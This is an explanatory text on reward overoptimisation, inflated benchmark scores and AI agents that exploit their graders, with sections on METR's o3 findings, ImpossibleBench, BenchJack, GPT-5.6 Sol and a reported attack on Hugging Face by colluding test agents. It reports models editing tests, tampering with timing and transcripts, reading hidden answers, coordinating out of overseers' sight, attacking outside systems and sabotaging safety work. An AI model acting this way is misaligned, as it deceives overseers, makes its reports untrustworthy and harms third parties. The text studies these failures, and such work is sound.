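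"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" found that the size of the language model had less effect than expected. The paper compared models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started with better answers and gained less from optimisation, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Only these two sizes were tested, so much larger models may behave differently.

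Some newer methods train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found over-optimisation in these methods too, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to human ones. The formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well. Correcting for the length of answers did not remove the problem and may have made it worse, so length alone does not explain it.

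Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of data, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias proposed one in September 2026 in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had between 0.6 billion and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then used each one to choose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts.

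The highest gold reward grew roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. This growth is very slow, since √(log M) rises only from 2.5 to 3.6 as M goes from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation in peak reward, while one based on √M explained 80.3%. A formula based on log M did almost as well, at 99.0%, and only the results from the larger proxies favoured √(log M) over it. The pattern also held, though a little less closely, when random noise reversed about a third of the preferences.

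Aouad and colleagues derive the rule by assuming that the true rewards of answers are independent and normally distributed, and that nobody knows them when choosing which answers to compare. Under these assumptions, the limit on KL divergence should grow with the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons, so doubling that number justifies raising the limit by only about 0.7. They have not yet tested the rule with human preferences. They also tested it only by selecting or reweighting answers that a fixed model had already written, so it may not hold when training changes the model.

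### Where the gold model differs from people

A gold reward model makes these experiments affordable, but it is also a proxy. Gao and colleagues measured the gap between a small reward model and the large gold model, but not the gap between the gold model and what people want. A person comparing answers may choose one that only looks right. In an earlier experiment that they mention, a robotic hand trained on human feedback learned to appear to grasp a ball without holding it. If the gold model gives high scores to such tricks, a policy that uses them will look like a success.

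The proxy and gold models may also share mistakes. Gao and colleagues used the same GPT-3 design for both and warn that correlation between reward models could keep their results from applying in real settings. If both models overrate confident answers, the gold score will keep rising after people would have noticed the answers getting worse. Quality as judged by people could then peak earlier than the experiment suggests.

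The curves also do not cover adversarial failure. Gao and colleagues expected that their formulas might break down once models could manipulate a grader, and they advised caution in extrapolating them. The general shape, a rise followed by a decline, is therefore more reliable than any particular value of α or β. Sahoo and Shenk's experiment also supports this caution. They scored their model against real answers, and its true reward stayed near zero throughout training, with no initial rise, because their proxy had so little to do with correctness.

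### Remedies inside training

The simplest remedy is to stop optimising the proxy early. Skalse and colleagues conclude that developers who optimise a reward can prevent hacking only by restricting the available policies or limiting optimisation. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) lists several other works that propose limiting optimisation power.

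It is hard to know when to stop optimising, because the proxy score doesn't show when the gold reward starts to fall. The coding team would have to pay experts to judge a sample of patches at intervals during training. It wouldn't need to find the exact peak, though. In the example with α = 1 and β = 0.2, any number of candidates between 150 and 22,000 gives a gold reward within 0.05 of the maximum. Stopping somewhat too early therefore lowers the gold reward only slightly, and it saves money.

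With a *KL penalty*, the training algorithm maximises the reward minus a multiple of the model's KL divergence from its starting point, so the model moves away only if the increase in reward outweighs the penalty. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty had the same effect as stopping early. At a given KL divergence, it produced a higher proxy score but no measurable improvement in gold reward. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

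Other evidence also suggests that a KL penalty can't make up for a bad proxy. Sahoo and Shenk used a small penalty (a multiplier of 0.02), and accuracy still collapsed. A stronger penalty might have preserved more of the original behaviour, but it wouldn't have rewarded correct answers. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why training on imperfect rewards has worked as well as it has.

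A developer can reduce the proxy's errors with an *ensemble*, training several reward models and using their average score or, more cautiously, the lowest. In the example with 1,000 patches, averaging four judges with independent errors would cut the error variance from 1 to 0.25 and raise the winner's true quality from 2.3 to 2.9. But if half of each judge's error variance came from a mistake they all shared, four judges would raise it only to 2.5, and no number of judges would raise it beyond about 2.6. Eisenstein and colleagues found in 2023 that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". If none of the models measures a particular quality, the ensemble won't measure it either.

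Developers can also collect comparisons of the model's newer answers as it changes, and retrain the reward model on them. Gao and colleagues estimate that, in reinforcement learning, covering the same total distance *d* in *k* rounds, each with a new reward model, raises the final gold reward by β*d* log *k*. With β = 0.2 and *d* = 2.5, four rounds instead of one would add about 0.7. The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, but Gao and colleagues did not test these assumptions. New comparisons also do not change the regressional part of the error.

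*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses feedback to correct an existing proxy. It gives a proof that the best policy under the corrected proxy earns at least as much true reward as the starting policy. That rules out hacking as Laidlaw and colleagues define it, though a policy could meet this standard and still earn much less true reward than at its peak.

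Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell similarly conclude that, in their model, people can guarantee steady improvement by repeatedly changing the proxy to include the attributes that currently add the most value for the resources they use. This guarantee requires the optimiser to waste no resources and to change the world slowly enough for people to update the proxy in time. On the example platform, the designers would have to add diversity and well-being by the time all four attributes reached 5, while the proxy was still rising.

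## How developers inflate benchmark scores

Developers can also raise a benchmark score by choosing what to train a model on and which results to publish. These practices don't require the model to exploit its grader, and many of them break no rules.

### Test questions in the training data

Companies train language models on text from the public web, which also contains most benchmarks. This text may include a benchmark itself, a forum post that works through one of its questions, or another dataset built from it. Developers can search for strings of words that appear in both the training data and the test, and delete the matches. However, *BAITBENCH* cites earlier studies in which such searches missed paraphrased questions and derived datasets.

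Suppose a model would pass a share *p* of the tasks without memorisation, but has memorised the answers to a share *c* of them and always passes those. If the memorised tasks are of average difficulty, its score is *p* + *c*(1 − *p*). With a tenth of the tasks memorised, a model that would otherwise score 40% scores 46%, and one that would otherwise score 80% scores 82%. The stronger model gains fewer points, but its gain can still change the ranking at the top of a leaderboard, where models may be only a point or two apart.

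A developer can check training data for more than exact copies of test items. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a comparison of 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks. The comparison looks for identical passages, near-duplicates and tasks that mean the same thing. It covers only those training tasks, so it can't reveal what data was used at an earlier stage of a model's training.

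### How outsiders look for contamination

Outsiders rarely have a model's training data, but they can write a new test of the same kind and see whether scores fall. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. They had annotators write a new set, GSM1k, to match GSM8K in style and difficulty. To check the match, Zhang and colleagues showed people four old problems and one new one. People picked out the new problem in 21.83% of 1,205 attempts. Guessing would have given 20%, a difference small enough to be chance.

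Several families of models, including Phi and Mistral, scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, while the leading models of the time showed little sign of a drop. These models are now obsolete, but the method is still useful. It has two weaknesses. If the new test is slightly harder, the resulting drop in scores can be mistaken for contamination, as the replication of ImageNet showed. The method also fails to detect that a model was drilled on thousands of other school word problems, because such a model will do well on both tests.

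LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, uses publication dates instead. It collects coding problems as they appear and records their dates, so testers can limit a model's score to problems published after its training data ends. In early results, a DeepSeek coding model did markedly worse on problems published from about September 2023, which suggests that it had trained on older ones. The method works only if testers know when a model's training data ends. It also can't rule out that a "new" problem is a variation on an old one, and each batch of problems stops being a fair test for later models that train on it.

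A tester who has a model's training data can compare its scores on familiar and unfamiliar tasks. Ganhotra cites a 2024 study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan of two older programming benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, which found gaps of 32 to 62.5% between scores on the problems most similar to the training data and scores on those least similar. Some of this may be ordinary learning, since people write more about common problems, which may also be easier.

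*Memorisation probes* are attempts to make the model repeat test material. OpenAI used them in its audit of SWE-bench Verified. By the spring of 2026, developers were putting warnings next to their own results. Ganhotra reports that OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-5.5 marked the SWE-Bench Pro score with an asterisk and a note that "labs have noted evidence of memorization". Anthropic disclosed in a footnote to its Claude Opus 4.7 release that its screens had flagged some of the problems in three versions of SWE-bench. Ganhotra complains that both companies kept reporting the scores.

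Probing a model for memorized material doesn't establish whether it relied on memory to solve a task, because the model may recite material it didn't need or use material in an answer that it doesn't recite on request.

### Training for the type of task

Even if neither of two models was trained on the test itself, one can be better prepared for it because its developers used knowledge of the evaluation tasks during training. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this "training on the test task". Qwen's developers, for example, included examples of instructions and answers in the first stage of training. The developers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their mixtures of training data partly based on trial models' benchmark scores. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues consider such practices acceptable, or at least unavoidable.

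One study compared 56 base models, which have not had the extra training that turns a model into an assistant. It split them into those from before November 2023, around when developers' technical reports started to mention practices that can inflate scores, and those released later. The models were tested on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. Among models trained with the same amount of computing, the newer ones scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K.

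Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then trained every model on the same data for each benchmark. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. Afterwards, the difference between newer and older models was small and not statistically significant. The older models had improved a great deal and the newer ones much less, as you would expect if the newer ones had already been trained on similar data.

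They also created the advantage artificially by giving this preparation to copies of the older models. The copies outscored the unprepared originals by a margin similar to that between the newer and older models. When they then trained the copies and the originals on the same material, the gap disappeared.

Memorised answers could explain newer models' lead on MMLU, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues changed the form of the questions. Two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, normally test which of several answers the model rates as the most probable continuation of the question. Newer models had no significant lead in this form, but they had a large one when the researchers listed the same answers as options to choose from. When the researchers removed the list of options from MMLU, the newer models' lead vanished. Memorised answers should have helped in both forms, so the newer models were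 probably better at multiple-choice questions, without necessarily knowing more.

The adjustment also changed the ranking of individual models. On GSM8K, models moved by 7.7 places on average and by as many as 21. The apparent progress since November 2023 in performance for a given amount of computing shrank to about a sixth of its original size.

The newer models may still have been better in practice. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters roughly matched Llama 2 with 70 billion after using similar training compute, and a smaller model is much cheaper to run. The study covers only models with published details and no more than 70 billion parameters, so it can't show how much of today's progress comes from practice on the test task.

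Whether such training counts as real learning depends on what the score is used to show. Practice on word problems makes a model more useful to people who want school word problems solved, and a higher GSM8K score reflects that. But if a company presents its model's MMLU score as evidence of medical or legal knowledge, practice at choosing between listed options distorts the result. The coding team could train its assistant on thousands of other repaired bugs and reasonably expect better repairs. But if the assistant learned to guess which function names the benchmark's tests require, its score would rise without any benefit to users.

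Even useful practice can make a comparison misleading. A company may credit its lead to a better model design when its rival would have caught up after the same practice. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare this to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers didn't ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up. The researchers likewise propose that testers prepare all models equally before comparing them. This takes extra computing and a lot of suitable training material, which may not exist for an unusual task. It is also difficult when one developer has material that nobody else can use.

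### Publishing the best of many results

A company can inflate its score without such training by testing several variants and publishing the best result. Suppose it tests 20 variants that would all pass 80% of tasks in the long run. On 500 tasks, the standard error of each score is 1.79 points. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the published score is on average 1.87 × 1.79 = 3.3 points too high.

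This assumes that each variant is tested on its own 500 tasks. If all the variants are tested on the same tasks, and any two get different results on a tenth of them, as the coding team's two versions did, the bias is about 1.9 points. Retesting the winner on fresh tasks would remove the bias. But a reader who sees only the winning score can't correct for it without knowing how many variants the company tried.

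Companies can also choose the benchmark. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 announcement included a score of 73.1% on an internal programming test, up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI gave no scores for other companies' models and did not disclose what the test contained, so outsiders can't check whether the gain is real.

### Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena

On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard run by LMArena, a visitor types any prompt, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into scores. It gives each model *i* a strength π*ᵢ* and assumes that model *i* beats model *j* with probability π*ᵢ*/(π*ᵢ* + π*ⱼ*). On the Arena's scale, a model that leads another by 100 points should beat it about 64% of the time.

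Meta released Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download in April 2025. Its launch announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced, advertised an Arena score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version", which was not the version Meta had released. LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the contests show that this version consistently wrote longer, more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. The public version ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it.

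In a statement quoted by Willison, LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena also said it was updating its policies. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the rules did not specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had labelled the model "Experimental". Meta told reporters that it experiments with many versions and that this one was optimised for chat.

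The word "experimental" was accurate, but a reader of the launch announcement could easily attribute the score to the public version. That version was still a decent model. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks it 15th of 101 models at its release on an index that combines many benchmarks.

Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, as The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* recounts. He was leaving on bad terms, but his description fits what happened on the Arena.

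### The dispute over private testing

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies had been testing many unreleased variants on the Arena. They collected random contests between January and March 2025 and attributed the anonymous models to their makers. They counted 10 private variants from Google and, in the run-up to Llama 4, 27 from Meta. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for images. The researchers found none from academic laboratories. Companies did not have to publish the scores of variants they dropped.

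Several of the researchers work for Cohere, a company whose models compete on the Arena. They disclose this and say they began investigating after noticing that the Arena showed one of their models less often than its rivals. They have evidence that Meta could pick the best of 27 variants, but they could not see the private scores, so they cannot tell whether it did or how much it gained.

To estimate the possible gain, Singh and colleagues simulated a company choosing the best of several variants. They report inconsistent gains, about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objects that the result depends entirely on how much the variants differ, and that the researchers chose this amount arbitrarily. It estimates that selection adds about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and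 that the effect fades as new visitors vote on the released model.

A rough calculation supports LMArena's claim about how much of the gain comes from luck. With 3,000 votes in evenly matched contests, the standard error of a score is about 6 points. The best of 50 equally good variants would therefore score about 14 points too high, and the best of 27 about 13.

Singh and colleagues also tested this by submitting the same model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. LMArena correctly replied that the gap is only noise because the margins of error overlap, but a company that could keep the higher score would benefit from that noise. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, a gap that may reflect both luck and a real difference.

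*Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note with the same objections, distinguishes between these two sources of gain. Noise disappears as votes accumulate, while helping a company find its best variant is "part of a benchmark's job". This is a good defence if Arena votes measure what users want. If visitors favour long answers with emoticons, the company will pick the variant that writes most in that style, and fresh votes will confirm the choice. More votes wouldn't have exposed the problem with the experimental Maverick, because visitors did prefer its answers. The problem was that Meta had released a different model.

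LMArena first replied that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. Willison found this disappointing, because a company could still test dozens of variants, release the one with the highest score and leave the rest unpublished. LMArena also says its testing policy has been public since March 2024 and that any developer may submit variants if LMArena has capacity. It promised to state this more clearly. If a company has tested more than ten variants in parallel, LMArena will mark the released model's score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes come in.

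### What the 112% refers to

Singh and colleagues found a 112% gain in model performance in an experiment on training, but some accounts of the dispute attribute it to private testing. Companies receive visitors' prompts when their models take part in the Arena, and the researchers estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data. Old prompts also help to predict new ones, since 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025.

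The researchers trained three copies of a model with 7 billion parameters, changing only the share of Arena data in the training material. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 prompts from Arena visitors, with GPT-4o as the judge. They also ran the copies on MMLU for comparison.

| Share of Arena data in training | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
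| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The rise from 23.5% to 49.9% is 26.4 points, or 112% of the starting value. None of it came from choosing among variants. LMArena objects that the experiment supports no claim about the Arena itself, because no Arena visitor voted on the answers. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its rankings had a 98.6% correlation with the Arena's, but that correlation was measured on existing models and may not hold for one trained specifically on Arena prompts.

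The experiment is good evidence that training on Arena prompts raises scores on similar prompts, but weaker evidence that the improvement is worthless to users. Singh and colleagues interpret the flat MMLU scores as a sign of overfitting, but MMLU tests academic knowledge, and a model can get better at conversation without learning more history.

### Who gains from a high score

Developers use benchmark scores to sell their models. Ganhotra cites a survey of 100 heads of corporate IT, which found that outside benchmark scores had become a routine part of choosing a model. He imagines an engineering director who sees a score of 70% in a sales presentation and reorganises a team around the product. It may take the director months to discover that the product can't do the work, and the seller has benefited by then. A developer that reports a more cautious figure risks losing the sale to a less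 cautious competitor.

Honest teams can inflate scores in the same way, because each step looks like normal engineering. They look for a fault in the harness when a score is low, but rarely when it is high. They also repeatedly use the same benchmark to choose between snapshots and data mixtures.

Suppose the coding team's assistant would pass 78% of fresh tasks, but the team doesn't know that its training data includes the fixes for 5% of the benchmark. This raises the expected score to about 79%. The team then tests 20 equally good snapshots on the same 500 tasks and keeps the highest-scoring one, which adds almost 2 points. The team announces 81%, believing the score is accurate.

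## AI systems that exploit their graders

A model can also raise its score without its developer's help, by editing the tests or finding a stored copy of the answer. This reward hacking is now so common in the strongest models that some measurements of their abilities are almost meaningless.

### How training teaches it

Sham repairs that pass the tests earn the same reward as real ones, so what the model learns depends on how often it produces each. Suppose that on a set of hard bugs, the coding team's assistant repairs the fault in 1% of its attempts and produces a sham that passes the tests in 5%. Out of 1,000 attempts, the training algorithm rewards 10 repairs and 50 shams. Over many rounds, the model mostly learns to write shams, and it may also start writing them for bugs it could have repaired.

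Some habits learned this way are harmless. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) recounts a case that OpenAI disclosed in April 2026, in which a reward model gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models trained on those scores learned to mention them, OpenAI used their answers to fine-tune new models, and several models began mentioning them excessively. The models over-optimised for a faulty reward model and did not have to interfere with anything to do so. Coding agents have more opportunities to interfere with their grader, because they can run programs and often work on the same computer as the grader.

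### Exploiting a task or misunderstanding it

Early AI systems that hacked their rewards usually did so without knowing what their designers intended. One that played the boat-racing game CoastRunners, for example, had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game represented, so it couldn't have known how people meant the game to be played.

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) argues that recent AI systems exploit their graders even when they understand what users want. In one task, METR asked OpenAI's model o3 to write a fast program for a graphics processor. o3's program took the answer the grader had already computed and interfered with the timing, so it appeared to run almost infinitely fast. When METR asked o3 ten times whether its plan adhered to the user's intention, it answered "no" every time.

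A model's answer afterwards doesn't prove that it considered the user's intention while writing the program. On some other tasks, o3 reliably answered that its exploits were what the user wanted. METR also thinks models may treat its tests as a game in which unconventional solutions are part of the challenge.

The private reasoning that o3 writes before it answers is better evidence. METR built a program to flag reasoning about reward hacking, and OpenAI ran it on o3's reasoning for 2,752 of METR's past queries. OpenAI then shared the 15 most suspicious cases and 10 chosen at random from the rest. METR's reviewers confirmed that the flagged reasoning discussed the exploits in much the same terms as o3's visible output, so in those cases, at least, the exploit was planned.

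### How often models do it

o3's rate of reward hacking depends heavily on the task, so a single overall figure would mostly reflect the mix of tasks. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* found reward hacking by o3 in 39 of 128 runs (about 30%) on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 runs (0.7%) on HCAST, a broader set of software tasks. On one RE-Bench task, o3 did it in every run. METR suggests that this may be because RE-Bench shows the model the entire scoring program, which makes the program easier to bypass and may also put the idea of bypassing it in the model's context. The RE-Bench tasks may also be harder.

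These counts are probably too low, because each of METR's two detection methods misses some cases. METR found suspicious runs either by looking for implausibly high scores or by having another model read the transcripts (the records of what the agent did), and then checked them by hand. When it compared the two methods on runs by an older Claude model, both found the same two cases, the reading model found two more, and the high scores revealed one that the reading model had missed. These are too few cases to estimate a reliable error rate.

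Reviewers also have to decide what counts as reward hacking. In one task, o3 often wrote code to read stored answers from the computer, although there were none. METR counted these attempts as reward hacking but admitted that they weren't clearly cheating.

Telling o3 not to cheat hardly helped. On one task it planned an exploit in 80% of runs with the original instructions. As MIRI reproduces METR's results, the rate was 95% when the instructions asked for only the methods that the task's designer likely intended. With 20 runs for each wording, that is 16 runs against 19, a difference small enough to be noise, but it gives no sign that the request worked. People who attempted METR's tasks could earn money for high scores, and METR knows of only one who used an exploit of this kind. (A few forgot to start the clock on time, or chose not to, a form of cheating that models don't have available.)

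The behaviour continued in later models. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a risk report for which METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* cites METR's finding that 16% of successful runs on the hardest tasks involved cheating. One agent accidentally saw the correct answer to an estimation task, then widened its margin of error so that the result would not look "implausibly tight".

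### Tasks that no honest program can pass

On an ordinary benchmark, someone has to judge whether each passing run was honest. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) removes the need for this judgement by making the tasks impossible to pass honestly. It takes programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified and LiveCodeBench and changes the tests to contradict the written description. For example, if the description implies that a function should return 4, the altered test might require 5. Models are told to follow the description and leave the tests alone, so they can pass only by violating these instructions, and the ideal score is 0%.

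The *one-off* version of each task changes the expected result of one test. The *conflicting* version keeps the original test and adds a copy that requires a different result. On tasks based on SWE-bench, GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off versions and 54% of the conflicting versions. It passed only 2.9% of the one-off tasks from LiveCodeBench, which involve a single file.

The 54% is stronger evidence of exploitation, because a conflicting task leaves much less room for doubt about what the model is doing. No ordinary program can give both of the answers the tests require. On a one-off task, a model could reasonably suspect that the description is out of date and the test is right. Claude Opus 4.1 once said it followed the test to preserve compatibility with older code, and Zhong and colleagues can't tell whether this was an excuse or a misunderstanding. To pass the conflicting tests, models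 edited them, wrote code that recognised the test, changed how the program compares values, or kept a hidden count so that the same question got a different answer the second time.

These rates come from tasks with no honest solution, so they don't show how often the same models cheat on ordinary work. They are more useful for comparing conditions, and small changes to the set-up had large effects.

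| Change to the set-up | Tasks | Model | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | Conflicting, LiveCodeBench | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | Conflicting, SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter instructions | Conflicting, SWE-bench | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| Option to stop and ask for a person | Conflicting, SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
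| Option to stop and ask for a person | Conflicting, SWE-bench | o3 | 49% | 12% |

The strict instructions in *ImpossibleBench*, which produced the drop from 92% to 1%, may have worked better than METR's because they also told the model to stop and explain if it found a faulty test. This gave it an acceptable alternative to passing. METR mostly told o3 what not to do, and prohibition alone doesn't seem to explain the drop, since even the looser instructions in *ImpossibleBench* forbade changing the tests. The option to ask for a person also provided an alternative, though it had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

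Hiding the tests cut successful cheating to almost nothing, but it also lowered performance on the original benchmark, since programmers normally use tests to find their mistakes. Making the tests read-only restored that performance and stopped models from editing them, but not from using other exploits. Averaged over all models, repeated attempts with feedback raised the honest pass rate on SWE-bench from 80% to 83%, but also raised cheating on the conflicting tasks from 33% to 38%.

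Zhong and colleagues found that the easier the original task was, the more often models cheated on its impossible version. They suggest this is because an agent has to understand a complicated program even to find a shortcut through it.

### Benchmarks that an agent can pass without solving anything

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchJack, an AI coding agent built by a team from the University of California, Berkeley. BenchJack examines a benchmark's software, lists its weaknesses and writes an exploit to get the highest possible score without doing any of the tasks. The exploit has to go through the benchmark's official procedure and use only information and actions that a model would have during a normal test.

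BenchJack produced a working exploit for each of the ten benchmarks it examined and reached near-perfect scores on nine, including SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench. It reported 219 flaws, most of which affected either one task or every task in a benchmark. The most damaging flaws were in the benchmarks' overall design. Some benchmarks run the agent and the grader in the same environment, so the agent can change what the grader relies on. Others accept test results that the agent's code can alter, and a few leave the answers where the agent can reach them.

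Wang and colleagues then had a second coding agent repair the benchmarks. Its patches stopped almost all of the original exploits, but BenchJack found new ones when it attacked again. One round of repairs cut the share of hackable tasks by more than half on only four benchmarks. Three rounds brought that share below 10% on these four and to zero on two of them, WebArena and OSWorld, though exploits that BenchJack missed may remain. The other benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, need a redesign that separates the agent from the grader.

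These findings do not show that models earned their published scores by cheating. BenchJack was told to look for exploits, while a company's model is normally told to fix bugs. The best published scores on SWE-bench Verified also rose gradually, whereas a model that routinely used the exploit BenchJack found would have scored close to 100%. To tell whether a particular score was earned by cheating, researchers have to examine that model's own runs. Wang and colleagues cite one case in which a model did cheat, the coding model IQuest-Coder-V1, whose developers claimed 81.4% on SWE-bench. It got about a quarter of its correct answers by copying the original fixes from the project's stored history. Counting those answers as failures would lower its score to about 61%.

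### One model, three time horizons

Evaluators who read the runs and find cheating still have to decide how to count it. METR (2026) faced this problem in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had a higher detected cheating rate than any public model METR had tested with its standard harness. In some runs, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the secret tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

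METR was trying to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's *50% time horizon*. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains this as the time a person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The metric does not measure how long the model can run.

| How METR counts cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
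| As failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given; far beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The rule for scoring cheating can greatly change a model's measured horizon. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 40 hours. It solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 30%, so its 50% horizon is shorter than 40 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70% and the horizon is longer. If the evaluator drops the four cheating runs, the model has solved three of six, so the rate is 50% and the horizon is 40 hours.

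Each rule makes a different assumption about what would have happened without the exploit. Counting cheating as failure treats the model as unable to do those tasks, though it may simply have taken the easier route. This is reasonable for a customer, who gets no working program either way, but it can understate the model's capability. Leaving the runs out assumes the model would have done as well on them as on the rest. It also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the upper limit is more than five years of full-time work. Counting cheating as success measures how well the model gets past METR's graders.

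The choice also changes how the model compares with its rivals. At 11.3 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol is roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out. At 270 hours, it would be far ahead of both. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing ones, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied.

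OpenAI also had the right to review and approve METR's post. METR understood that the review covered only confidential material, and reports that it changed no conclusions as a result. But it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI studying the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) traces the attack to the agents' efforts to deceive a grader.

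The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of computer security tasks. In each task, an agent is given a program with a particular weakness and must use that weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. *ExploitGym* estimates that 30 to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited in the intended way. Those tasks unintentionally resembled the ones in *ImpossibleBench*, but the agents had far more computing power and their environment was poorly sealed.

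OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. Within hours they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. Submitting the flag would have earned full marks, because OpenAI's set-up checked only the flag. However, the agents had read the ExploitGym paper and wrongly inferred that the grader would also read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained without solving the task. They spent the following days trying to defeat that supposed check.

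Some agents worked on replacing the target programs with easier ones, and others on altering their transcripts or tampering with the grading. About 700 agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, hoping to find records of other ExploitGym runs that would reveal how the grader worked. They did so even though they noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task. METR concludes that learning how the grader worked seemed to matter more to them than finding correct solutions, since many were already confident that their tasks were impossible.

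At least 20% of the agents in METR's data expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked entries, all of them small tests. Whenever METR saw agents reason about tampering, they were trying to fool the automated grader rather than a person. METR found no sign that the agents had discovered a general way to fool the grader by 13 July, the end of the period it studied.

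The investigators had over a thousand extremely long transcripts, far more than they could read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although about 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of that model. The model made errors that the investigators took some time to notice, and it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though METR states that, except where noted, the removals did not affect its conclusions. The investigation did not cover how the agents' training had produced this behaviour.

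### Whether reward hacking spreads to other misconduct

Some earlier experiments did examine the effects of training. Zhong and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Denison and colleagues in which models trained on simple, easily gamed tasks went on to exploit more complex ones. The models sometimes altered their own reward function and tried to avoid detection.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on coding tests, either through extra training documents or in its instructions. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training programme that they knew were vulnerable to those methods. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. They also tested it for kinds of misconduct that the training had never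 rewarded.

This misconduct increased around the time the model learned to cheat. When the researchers asked the model about its goals, it reasoned about hiding its real aims behind acceptable ones in about half of its responses. When they had it work on the code of a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time, in ways that would have made reward hacking harder to detect.

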